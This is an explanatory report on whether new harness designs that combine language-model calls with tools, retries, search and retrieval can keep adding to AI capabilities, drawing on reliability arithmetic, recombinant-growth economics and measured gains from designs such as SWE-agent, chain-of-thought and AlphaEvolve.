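# Will New Ways of Combining Language Model Calls and Tools Keep Adding to AI Capabilities?

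## What is a design for combining model calls and tools?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns text. AI systems that write software or carry out other long tasks usually consist of such a model and an ordinary computer program, which engineers call a harness. The harness selects the model's input text, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and runs the model again, sometimes hundreds of times for one task. A design is a particular way for a harness to combine model calls with searches, tools, stored notes and checks.

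Developers can change a design without retraining the model. Some forecasters therefore expect new designs to keep raising AI capabilities even if models stopped improving, while others expect better models to make most designs unnecessary. The dispute matters for safety testing as well as forecasting because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, a test of an AI agent measures the harness and the model together.

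### One bug, call by call

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a real bug, reported by a user, of the kind that harnesses now handle. Code in a 3,093-line file of a Python package chooses a method for solving an equation, and it sometimes chooses the wrong one because it never checks that all the powers in the equation are the same.

The harness begins by assembling an input. In Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, the input contains standing instructions, a description of each tool the model may ask for, a note on the working folder and the user's request (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). In one model call, the harness sends this input to the model and gets a response back. The model receives the text as tokens (integers that stand for entries in its vocabulary) and produces output tokens, which the software turns back into text. The response is either a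 final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as one that runs a command to list the files in a folder.

That request is only text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls, no loop, and no way to execute the tool call it generates. So the harness runs the command, appends the output to the earlier input, and sends the combined text back to the model as a second call. It repeats this cycle, called the control loop, until a response contains no tool request. Much of what looks like persistence in an AI agent comes from this loop.

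Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a likely sequence for a request to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The search is an example of retrieval, which means fetching text from outside the model and placing it in the input. SWE-agent's search commands return at most 50 hits, and its file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time. Once the input contained the faulty lines of the equation file, the model returned a sentence or two of reasoning and a command to replace lines 404 to 407. The harness replaced them and put the updated lines into the next input. If its syntax checker had found an error in the new code, the harness would have discarded the edit and prompted the model for another.

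Some systems use more elaborate retrieval, comparing passages by meaning through numerical representations (embeddings). But *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven harnesses and found none that did this for code. The harnesses relied on simpler methods, such as matching text and file names.

All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together. Since every call carries the history of the earlier ones, a long task can fill the window. SWE-agent shrinks all but the last five tool outputs to a single line each. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once the history passes a threshold. These methods lose information. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a conversation may disappear when Claude Code, its own coding harness, summarises.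 A harness can also hand part of the job to a subagent, a second run of a model with its own context window, which returns only a summary.

### Three meanings of "architecture"

People sometimes call these designs architectures, but that word has two other uses. It can mean the layout of the neural network, such as the Transformer. More loosely, it can also include the training method, the procedure that scores a model's output and adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network) accordingly. The argument about designs concerns only the program around the finished model. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, makes the same distinction. It includes code built around a language model but typically excludes fine-tuning (further training) and direct changes to the network's internal signals.

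In practice, the model and the program around it are not fully separate. Developers also run harnesses during training and use the results to update the weights, and some train a model on the same tool calls it will later make. But it is still possible to change the program around a finished model without changing the model itself, and this report is about that case.

Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) named the wider family "compound AI systems" in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a post first published on the Berkeley AI research blog. They define a compound AI system as one that works through "multiple interacting components, including multiple calls to models, retrievers, or external tools". They contrast it with an AI model, which is a statistical model, such as a Transformer that predicts the next token. They expected compound systems to remain the best way to get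 strong results even as models improved.

Their definition includes a program that fetches a few documents and then calls the model once. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, would exclude that program because his definition requires a loop, a tool interface, active management of the context, and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. The looser definition is more convenient for studying where capability gains come from, because a simple pipeline is also a design.

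"Scaffold" is the older word for the same thing. Anthropic writes "agent harness (or scaffold)", and Barbaste and colleagues call the two near-synonyms in practice. Hugging Face separates them, using "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and formats that the model works from and "harness" for the program that runs the loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives a good reason not to separate them: the harness reassembles the scaffold's contents while it runs, so the two do not stay distinct. An evaluation harness is different software, which sets test tasks for an agent and grades the outcome.

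Yang and colleagues measured how much a change of design can do when the model stays the same. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, 300 bug-fixing tasks. It solved 2.67% of them when a program retrieved likely files and asked for a fix without further interaction. With a loop and an ordinary command line it solved 11.0%, and with SWE-agent's own commands for searching, viewing and editing it solved 18.0%. A search tool that showed hits one by one reduced the score to 12.0%, below the 15.7% the system reached with no special search tool. The model tended to go through every hit, which could use up its budget or its context window.

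### Ten steps at 95%

Simple arithmetic shows how a program can improve results without changing the model's weights. Suppose a task takes ten steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of success is 0.95^10, or about 60%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) states that this calculation assumes the steps fail independently, accuracy stays constant, and the model never corrects itself.

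If the harness checks each step with a perfect checker and allows one retry, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Each step therefore succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the chain succeeds about 97.5% of the time. In general, with *k* steps, success rate *p* per attempt and up to *r* attempts per step, the chain succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*]^*k*. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the same formula.

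Without retries, the model's error rate per step would have to fall by a factor of twenty to match that. The retries add an average of only half an attempt to the chain, though the ten checks also take some compute. If the harness instead checks only the finished chain and allows one complete rerun, success rises to just 84%, and the average number of steps goes from 10 to 14.

These figures depend heavily on the perfect checker and the fresh second attempt. In the table below, the harness accepts the second attempt whatever its quality.

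| What happens at each step | One step succeeds | Ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 95% | 60% |
| Perfect checker, one retry | 99.75% | 97.5% |
| Checker rejects one right answer in ten | 99.3% | 93% |
| Checker passes one wrong answer in five | 98.8% | 89% |
| Checker passes half of the wrong answers | 97.4% | 77% |
| Perfect checker, but the retry works only half the time | 97.5% | 78% |
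| Perfect checker, but the retry always repeats the failure | 95% | 60% |

Software tests are imperfect checkers of this kind. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that unit tests, which try out a piece of code from the outside, can pass wrong code and reject right code. More retries do not stop wrong code from passing. If one wrong answer in five gets through, about 1% of accepted steps are wrong even with unlimited retries, and the ten-step chain cannot do better than about 90%. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue more generally that trying again does not lower the probability that a wrong answer passes, so accuracy has a ceiling whatever the computing budget. They also found, on two sets of short programming problems, that less accurate models got more wrong answers past the tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated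 this link on newer problem sets. A flawed checker therefore helps a weak model less than the model's many errors would suggest.

Repeated failures may be the bigger problem. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) compared two instances of the same model on the same missions. One failed 39.4% of them and the other 37.2%, so with independent failures both would have failed on 14.6%. Both failed on 36.3%. Where one instance passes its output to the next, an early failure could spread by itself, but the effect also appeared when the instances worked in parallel without access to each other's output. On these numbers the second instance succeeded on only about 8% of the missions that the first had failed. A retry that poor would lift the ten-step chain from 60% to 62%. (The figures are for whole missions, so they are a rough guide to single steps at best.)

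Switching models does not fully solve this. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested various models on 280 chains of 20 coding requests each. When two models both failed in a chain, they first failed on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% if the positions had been independent. Extra attempts helped somewhat, reducing the number of chains that no model completed from 44 after one try per model to 19 after eight.

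Showing the model its mistake can make things worse. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models repeated a failed tool call exactly on 19% of items once the failure was in their input, and on none before. Software can remedy this without changing the model's weights by blocking strings that have already failed.

The starting figure of 60% may also be too low. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks. One model passed the single tasks 94.9% of the time on average. Multiplying that rate across 20 tasks predicts about 35% for the full chain, but the model completed 72.7%. Part of the gap arose because the grading of a chain skipped some intermediate checks, but the paper attributes part of it to genuine competence. Failures that cluster in certain runs also raise the completion rate above the prediction, because they leave more runs with no failures.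 A higher starting rate leaves less for a design to add, and retries help less when the same failures recur, so both reduce the real gain below the textbook figure of about 38 points.

### Four routes to a gain

The retry is one mechanism among several. A design can improve on a single call by four routes, and most working systems combine them.

The most obvious thing a design can supply is outside information. A model's weights contain nothing about a private code base or about events after training. The retrieved lines of the equation file gave the model information it lacked, and the error output of a test does the same.

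Tools can also give exact results where a model only approximates them. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes exact arithmetic on large numbers as a known weakness of language models. A few lines of ordinary code do it without error. Zaharia and colleagues give the example of AlphaGeometry, a Google system in which a language model suggests constructions for a geometry problem and a symbolic engine works out what follows from them.

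Dividing the work keeps each call small and its input short. It also creates points where a harness can check intermediate results, which is why checking every step beat checking the finished chain in the arithmetic above. *LEAD* (2026) finds that models need this division to stay reliable on long step-by-step puzzles. But it also reports that if a model is consistently wrong on even one step, the chain fails, and a majority vote among several answers does not fix the error.

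The remaining route is to check attempts or choose among them. SWE-agent checks its attempts with a syntax checker. AlphaCode 2, Google's system for programming contests, generates up to a million candidate programs for a problem and then filters them.

A check helps little unless the harness responds sensibly to the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These percentages deserve some caution because a language model did the annotating, and a sample of failures cannot show how often checks succeed. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. In 56 runs the fault was in a plan or a policy, and a harness that restarted from a saved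 state would have repeated it.

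## Why would new designs keep appearing?

A syntax checker, a retry rule and a limit on search results are small pieces of ordinary software. A programmer can write one quickly and soon find out whether the system does better with it. People who expect a steady supply of new designs start from how easy this is. Their argument took shape in 2023 and early 2024, when harnesses were new, and it runs roughly like this:

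1. Trying a new design costs little, and many people can do it.
2. Designs consist of parts, which people can recombine in an enormous number of ways.
3. Few people had put much effort into designs, so easy improvements remained.
4. Changing the program around a model takes much less time than training a new model.
5. The designs that nobody has tried include many good ones.

If all of this is right, people should keep finding better designs, and AI capabilities should keep rising even if the models themselves don't improve. Each of the people below makes only part of this argument, usually with more doubt than the list reflects.

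### Who holds the premises, and how firmly

Seth Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, argued in 2023 that individuals and small firms can contribute new designs alongside large firms, because this work needs little computing power even at the frontier, unlike work on the models themselves. He had in mind early harnesses such as AutoGPT, a script that gave a language model a goal and called it repeatedly to plan and carry out the steps. He thought he could be wrong because calls to a leading model are slow and cost money, or because continued development of the models might overtake this approach altogether.

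*Scaffolded LLMs* (Fowler, 2023), a post about the safety of such systems, similarly argues that anyone who knows English can start adjusting a model's instructions, and that someone with a computer science degree and some free time could advance the state of the art, because the results come back quickly.

Herd also expected the parts of a harness to make each other more useful. In one of his examples, a system that keeps notes on past tasks has to order a hairbrush online. If the hard part is the order form, searching the notes for "hairbrush" may retrieve nothing helpful. An extra model call could first identify the hard part, and the harness could then look for notes on orders from similar websites. Better notes and the extra call would each make the other more useful. This was a thought experiment, and Herd expected that some of the additions he proposed would not work as well as they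 might.

In 2023, it seemed to Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, that nobody had invested much in harnesses compared with models, so there might be easy gains left. The claim that harnesses are neglected is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have built coding harnesses of their own. Even where it holds, it is mainly a reason to expect fast gains at the start, because easy improvements run out as people make them.

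On speed, Zaharia and colleagues observe that developers can often revise a system much faster than they can wait for a training run. They illustrate the possible payoff with invented numbers. Suppose the best model solves 30% of coding contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. A system that samples many answers from today's model and tests each one might reach 80%. (Such a system also spends far more computation on each problem, so the comparison flatters the design somewhat.)

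The remaining premise, that many good designs remain to be found, has the least support. Fowler stated it most directly in a reply to a comment on his post, where he suspected that "there is a rich design space for capabilities researchers to explore". He thought so because the harnesses of the time were simple. Voyager, a system that plays the video game Minecraft and writes small scripts to reuse later, had few components, and the leading ideas were still ones like using a cheaper model for easy decisions. In the same reply, he gave a 5–25% chance, with a question mark, that better harnesses would produce general intelligence, or at least a self-improving system that would lead to it.

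Existing designs are simple, which leaves room for more complicated ones but is only weak evidence that those would work better. An extra part can seem reasonable and still make a system worse. SWE-agent, for example, performed worse with a search tool that showed its model one result at a time than with no special search tool.

Low cost and quick revision help people try more designs, and recombination gives them more designs to try. But a forecaster can't infer from either what share of the designs are good. Zaharia and colleagues list the "vast" range of possible designs among the challenges of building these systems, because developers have to search it. Even a program that only retrieves documents and answers a question has 800 possible versions if developers can choose from ten retrieval methods, ten models and three optional extras (rewriting the query, reordering the results, checking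 the answer). The best choice for one part may also depend on the others.

### A harness could contain any program

Cotton-Barratt used a thought experiment to argue that the model sets no natural ceiling on what a harness can add. A harness is an ordinary program, so it could include any program from classical AI, the tradition in which people wrote a system's rules and search procedures by hand. The model would then not limit what the whole system could do. He called this wildly impractical, but thought it enough to reject the idea that each model has a certain latent potential, which an ideal harness would bring out but never exceed.

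Fowler reaches the same conclusion by considering circuits. A NOR gate is a logic component that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 0, and engineers can build any digital circuit from copies of it. A harness can use a language model as a NOR gate by giving it the rule and two input digits and having it return the output digit. With enough calls, a harness could therefore carry out any computation that a circuit can, though Fowler adds that this would be ridiculously inefficient.

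Using model calls as individual NOR gates is inefficient. A standard circuit for adding two binary digits and a carry uses nine NOR gates, so adding two 64-digit binary numbers takes 576 model calls. A processor does the same addition in about a billionth of a second. If each call is right 99.9% of the time and any error spoils the result, the answer is correct only about 56% of the time.

These constructions show that powerful designs exist, but not that anyone will find them. In the thought experiment, the harness would do just as well with a very poor model, or with no model at all, because the classical program does everything. Someone still has to write that program, and if people knew how to write one that could do open-ended research, they would not need the language model. Blind search is not a practical alternative, because there are 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible programs of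 just 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text.

Errors could also set a practical limit on harnesses, even though there is no logical limit. Fowler compares harnesses with quantum computers, which also have unreliable components. Theorems about quantum circuits show that if each component's error rate is below a threshold, a modest number of extra components can make the whole circuit reliable. But these theorems usually assume that errors are random, and Fowler expected language models to make highly correlated ones. The repeated failures described in the previous section suggest he was right to worry. He did not know whether the extra work of correcting errors would hold harnesses back, but he considered the question very important.

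Cotton-Barratt did not treat the lack of a ceiling as a forecast either. He thought the curve of returns was an empirical question (how much improvement each further bit of effort on harnesses brings). On some possible curves, better harnesses would help to produce still better ones, faster and faster. He guessed that the real curve is not quite steep enough for that, but said this felt like guesswork for such an important quantity.

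### Recipes and chicken ice cream

Economists have studied the closely related problem of whether an economy can keep growing by combining ideas it already has. In *Recombinant growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared research to an agricultural station that breeds new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. Each new variety can become a parent in later crosses, so the number of possible crosses grows very quickly. Weitzman concluded that growth would ultimately be limited by people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, not by the supply of possible ideas.

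The corresponding limit for harnesses is testing. If a designer can include or leave out each of twenty parts, there are 2^20 possible designs, a little over a million. At one trial a day, testing them all would take almost 2,900 years. A twenty-first part would double both the number of designs and the time needed to test them.

Most of those combinations may also be useless. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) recounts a seminar at which Paul Romer presented such calculations. The economist George Akerlof reportedly granted that the number of combinations was huge but asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!"

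Samuel Kortum dealt with this in a 1997 paper that Jones builds on. He treated each new idea as a random draw from a probability distribution of quality, and assumed that people use only the best idea so far. Bad draws then do no lasting harm, since people discard them. How much the best draw improves as the number of draws grows depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly ideas become rarer as their quality rises.

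### The best of N tries

Suppose people have tried *N* designs, and the quality of each is an independent draw from the same distribution. The next design has about a 1/*N* chance of being the best so far, because every design, including the newest, is equally likely to be the best. After 100 trials, the next design has about a 1% chance of setting a record.

Jones proves a stronger version. Write *Z* for the quality of the best design so far and *P*(*x*) for the probability that a new design is better than *x*. As *N* grows, the product *N* × *P*(*Z*) settles into a random quantity with an average of 1, for any continuous distribution. Roughly speaking, the best design sits at the level that one design in *N* would exceed. Solving *P*(*Z*) = 1/*N* gives its approximate quality:

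- If *P*(*x*) = e^(−*x*/*s*), an exponential distribution with average *s*, then *Z* is about *s* ln *N*.
- If *P*(*x*) = 1 − *x*, a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, then *Z* is about 1 − 1/*N*.
- If *P*(*x*) = *x*^(−β), a power law, then *Z* is about *N*^(1/β). A larger β means that very good designs are rarer.

The table gives the exact expected values. The power law has β = 2 and is scaled so that its average is also *s*.

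| Distribution of design quality | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Average effect of a new record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.990 | 0.999 | Closes half the remaining gap to 1 |
| Exponential, average *s* | 2.9*s* | 5.2*s* | 7.5*s* | Adds *s* |
| Power law, average *s* | 2.8*s* | 8.9*s* | 28*s* | Doubles the old best |

With a uniform distribution, ten trials get close to the best possible result. With an exponential one, the best result keeps improving, but each tenfold increase in trials adds the same 2.3*s*, so the first such gain after ten trials takes 90 more trials and the second takes another 900. With a power law, each tenfold increase roughly triples the best result. The best results under the exponential and the power law are almost impossible to tell apart after ten trials but differ by a factor of nearly four after 1,000. Someone who had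 seen only the first few designs could not have known which distribution they came from.

How fast people try new designs matters as much as the tail of the quality distribution. Suppose people try 100 designs every year and quality follows the exponential distribution. The best design reaches 5.2*s* in the first year, but the tenth year adds only about 0.1*s*. Gains would in principle continue forever, but the later ones would be too small for almost anyone to notice.

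If the total number of trials doubles every year instead, the same distribution gives a steady gain of about 0.7*s* a year. Under a power law with β = 2, the best design improves by about 41% a year, compounding. This is Kortum's result, in which he needed a power-law tail to get exponential growth from an exponentially growing number of trials.

Jones found that growth can also be exponential even with an exponential distribution of quality, if researchers evaluate every recipe they can make from their ingredients and the number of ingredients itself grows exponentially. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, 20 make about a million and 40 make about 1.1 trillion. The expected quality of the best recipe rises from 7.5*s* to 14*s* to 28*s*, about doubling each time.

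Harnesses consist of parts, so recombining those parts can produce many new designs. But in Jones's model, new recipes don't help until people learn how good they are, and at one trial a second, 1.1 trillion trials would take around 35,000 years. Recombination therefore speeds up progress only if people can evaluate designs in bulk or rule most of them out without a trial.

Engineers rule out many designs without testing them, such as a harness that deletes the user's request before calling the model. They also learn from earlier trials and concentrate on promising designs, so they should do better than random draws. Copying has the opposite effect. If 1,000 trials consist of 100 groups of ten near-identical designs, they are equivalent to about 100 independent draws, and the expected best under the exponential distribution is 5.2*s* instead of 7.5*s*. Designers borrow heavily from one another,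 so the independence that Jones assumes is probably the least realistic part of the model when applied to harnesses.

The model also assumes that everyone adopts the best draw. Fowler notes that in open-source development a design spreads when other programmers copy its code and build on it. They may copy the design that makes the best demonstration and overlook a better one, which would slow progress further.

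There is some evidence that recombination can keep an industry supplied with new products. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke down patented anti-allergic drugs into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined known groups in new ways and only 13% introduced a new group. The share with new groups fell over time. In Teng's economic model of the industry, removing recombination cuts growth by 80% in the short run and eventually stops it.

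Two details make this less encouraging for the argument about designs. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group got a stronger stock-market response and more citations in later patents, so new ingredients were worth more than new arrangements. Drug companies can also test efficiently in bulk, using equipment that screens up to millions of molecules. Teng mentions software built from reusable libraries as a similar case but did not measure it, and calls the evidence on combinatorial growth in general thin.

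### What anyone knows about the tail for harnesses

Future gains therefore depend on how fast the number of trials grows and on the tail of the distribution. Trials of harness designs cost little compared with training a model, and anyone with access to a model can run them. If AI systems can propose and test designs themselves, the number of trials could grow much faster than the number of engineers. Nobody has a count of trials, however, because people rarely write up designs that fail. An outsider cannot tell whether a good new design was one of ten attempts or one of 10,000.

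The shape of the tail is unknown, and *What is scaffolding*, an introductory article, describes the limits of the whole approach as unknown too. Even with a complete list of trials, the tail would be hard to estimate, because most of the information about it is in the size of the jumps between records, and there would be very few jumps. In 1,000 independent trials, the expected number of record-setting designs is only about 7.5, whatever the distribution.

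The answer also depends on the unit of measurement. A test score cannot exceed 100%, so gains on any one test must shrink near the top, even if designs are still improving quickly. Another measure is a design's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the improvement. Suppose gains in score follow an exponential distribution over some range, and each extra point would require the same percentage increase in training compute. The compute-equivalent gains then follow a power law. The same designs would have a thin tail when measured by score and a thick tail when measured by compute-equivalent gain, so forecasts of "diminishing returns" need to specify the scale.

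In practice, the distribution of design values also shifts. A new model changes the value of every existing design, making some more useful and others pointless, and a new tool adds an ingredient to build with. If designs were to keep adding capability "even if the models stand still," progress would depend on new ingredients and on trying more designs from the existing distribution.

Luck in testing can also make a design look better than it is. If 100 equally good designs each had an independent 50% chance of solving each of 300 tasks, the top scorer would be expected to solve about 57% of them. Someone who published only that result would report a gain of about seven points, and testing more designs would make the apparent gain larger. Retesting the winner on new tasks would show that the gain was luck, since its expected score there is 50%.

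## What have past designs added?

Between 2020 and 2025, researchers published about a dozen designs that shaped later harnesses. Most of the scores below come from the people who proposed the design and chose the test, so they are more likely to be too high than too low. The models tested before 2025 are now obsolete, but the results show how much a design could add to a model of its time.

### Looking things up

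Retrieval-augmented generation joins a language model to a search system. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words and used a neural network to turn each passage into a list of numbers. A second network did the same for each question, and the system fetched the five or ten passages whose numbers matched the question best. The language model then read the question together with a passage and assigned a probability to each possible answer. In one version of the system, the overall probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* was a weighted average over the fetched passages *z*:

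*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The weight *p*(*z* | *x*) was higher for passages that matched the question better.

On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, this system gave the exact right answer 44.5% of the time. T5, a model without retrieval, scored 34.5%, even though it had 11 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and this system's language model had only 400 million. But an earlier retrieval system, which copied its answers from the passages it found, had already reached 41.5%, so most of the ten-point gain came from looking things up, which was not new.

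Lewis and colleagues also showed that they could update the system without retraining it, by replacing the edition of Wikipedia it searched. They asked it about 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 edition and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 edition. When the edition and the leaders were from different years, it named 12% or fewer.

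In this first version, the designers trained the language model and part of the search system together, so it was not purely a program around a finished model. Most harnesses now skip that joint training and place the retrieved text in the input.

### Writing out the steps, and voting on the answer

The simplest design changes only the text of the input. By 2022, people often gave a model a few solved examples before the real question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the intermediate steps to those examples, and the model then wrote out steps before answering. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, and the model has to say how many it has now. The model answered 27 when the example contained only an answer, and correctly answered 9 when it also contained the steps.

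Eight such examples more than doubled the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The method did not help models with far fewer than about 100 billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. On problems that needed only one step, it raised scores very little or lowered them.

Wei and colleagues tried to find out why the steps helped. Perhaps the model just benefited from producing more text, so they had it write a row of dots before the answer. Perhaps the steps only brought relevant knowledge to the surface, so they had it write the steps after the answer. Both versions scored about the same as no steps at all, which suggests that the model really used what it had written. (Developers later trained models to write out such steps without any examples.)

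*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) added a vote to chain-of-thought prompting, sampling 40 chains of steps for each problem and taking the most common final answer. This raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% but required generating 40 times as much text. The score of a model with 20 billion parameters rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

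Voting works when wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers. A vote among 40 samples will then be right about 99% of the time. But if one particular wrong answer comes up 50% of the time, voting reduces the chance of success from 40% to about 25%. More samples would reduce it further. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

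### Acting in a loop

A model that only writes out reasoning steps cannot gather new information as it works. *ReAct* (2022) combined written reasoning with actions. At each step, the model can take an action, such as searching a page or opening a door in a text game, or it can write a thought. A thought can be any text, and it changes nothing in the environment but stays in the input for later calls. Given only a few examples, ReAct did better than earlier methods that used only reasoning or only actions.

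The explanation for the gain is in dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the examples and the thoughts on planning tasks, such as household chores in a text game. It concluded that the gain came mainly from examples that closely resembled the test tasks, not from mixing reasoning with action. Even replacing words with synonyms could disrupt the results. These findings make the original scores a poor guide to new tasks, but they don't show that the loop is useless, since an agent needs some way to act and observe.

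Reflexion (2023) added memory between attempts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a review of many such techniques, describes how it works. After an attempt, the harness gives the model its previous action and the outcome, and prompts it to explain how it could have done better. The harness then includes this reflection in the input for the next attempt. This improved GPT-4's results on programming, reasoning and multi-step text tasks. Reflexion depends on a usable signal about the outcome and a model that can learn from it. The small models described earlier that repeated failed tool calls received a usable signal but could not learn from it.

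AutoGPT drew far more attention than any of these. It prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into subtasks, then prioritize, store and carry them out, with access to the internet. In April 2023 it was the top trending project on GitHub. According to AISafety.info, some people expected progress on harnesses to be almost trivial from then on, and perhaps to lead to general intelligence, which has not happened.

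Despite this attention, AutoGPT had no measured gain. Davidson and colleagues could not score it separately, and their review includes it as a baseline that Voyager, the Minecraft system, easily beat. They also describe a 2023 test of four other agents on realistic tasks. The agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a set of files, but none could do the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. A to-do list and a loop could keep a model working towards a goal, but they did not make it good enough at the individual steps.

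A year later, SWE-agent used a similar loop for a narrower job, and its designers measured what their changes added. As the first section described, replacing the ordinary command line raised GPT-4 Turbo's bug-fixing score by seven points. This is much less exciting than an AI that pursues any goal you give it, but other engineers could build on the result.

### Searching through thoughts and programs

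Chain-of-thought prompting follows one line of reasoning to the end, even if the first step was a mistake. Tree of Thoughts, another design from 2023, lets a program back up and try a different step. One of its test tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 10 − 4 = 6 as a first step, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. The program has the model rate how promising this position is, compares the rating with those for other first steps and continues from the best ones. One solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

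The design beat chain-of-thought prompting and voting on three tasks that its designers had introduced to test it. Davidson and colleagues note that the tasks were simple compared with real programming. For the Game of 24, they count about 70 positions per problem and four model calls per position, and estimate that the design used over 100 times as much computation as one chain of thought.

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) combined this kind of search with actions and reflection on failures. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a few examples in its input, but used about 80 times as much computation per problem as a single answer from GPT-3.5. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, LATS scored 71 and ReAct scored 32.

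Google DeepMind's FunSearch searched over programs instead of steps. Its designers applied it to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three lie on a line. A language model wrote new versions of programs that construct such sets, and ordinary code scored the results. AISafety.info describes the new solutions as significantly better than the best human ones, and calls the result one of the first scientific discoveries that depended critically on a language model.

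AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, extended the same idea to more kinds of code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its loop:

1. A user supplies an evaluator, a program that scores candidate solutions.
2. The system keeps a population of programs and picks some of the better ones.
3. A language model changes them to make new candidates.
4. The evaluator scores the candidates, and the system repeats the process with the improved population.

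A search that keeps only the top-scoring programs can get stuck, because the population soon fills with near-copies. AlphaEvolve therefore uses older methods from evolutionary computing, island models and MAP-Elites (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). Island models keep several populations that evolve mostly separately. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, for example the best short one and the best long one, even if the short one scores worse.

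*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among the design's uses. Researchers in these areas usually compare a new result with the best known solution. Beating that solution shows that the whole system is useful, but it doesn't show how much the design adds to the model.

People also do a lot of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out how to specify their problems so that AlphaEvolve would find valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also needs problems whose solutions a program can score, and most research questions don't meet that requirement.

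Others have copied AlphaEvolve's design. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. This suggests the results don't depend on anything secret in the original, at least for problems like these.

### Inputs too long to read

Models often do worse as their inputs get longer, even when everything fits in the context window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a harness that stores the user's input as a variable in a running Python session instead of in the context window. In the first call, the model gets only a short description of the variable, such as its length and opening words, and writes code to inspect parts of it. The harness runs the code and returns a shortened version of the output.

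The code itself can call a language model. The code might split a document into 1,000 pieces, send each one to a model with the same question and store the answers in a list. A three-line loop can make thousands of these requests, whereas in an ordinary harness with subagents the model has to write out each one, which limits how many it can make.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, and used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls made from within the code. One test required finding information in a code base, and another required finding it in 1,000 documents. OOLONG required classifying almost every line of a long text and then combining the results. OOLONG-Pairs required checking almost every pair of entries, or about half a million pairs for 1,000 entries. The table gives scores out of 100.

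| System | Code base | 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive design, no calls from code | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive design, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive design, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

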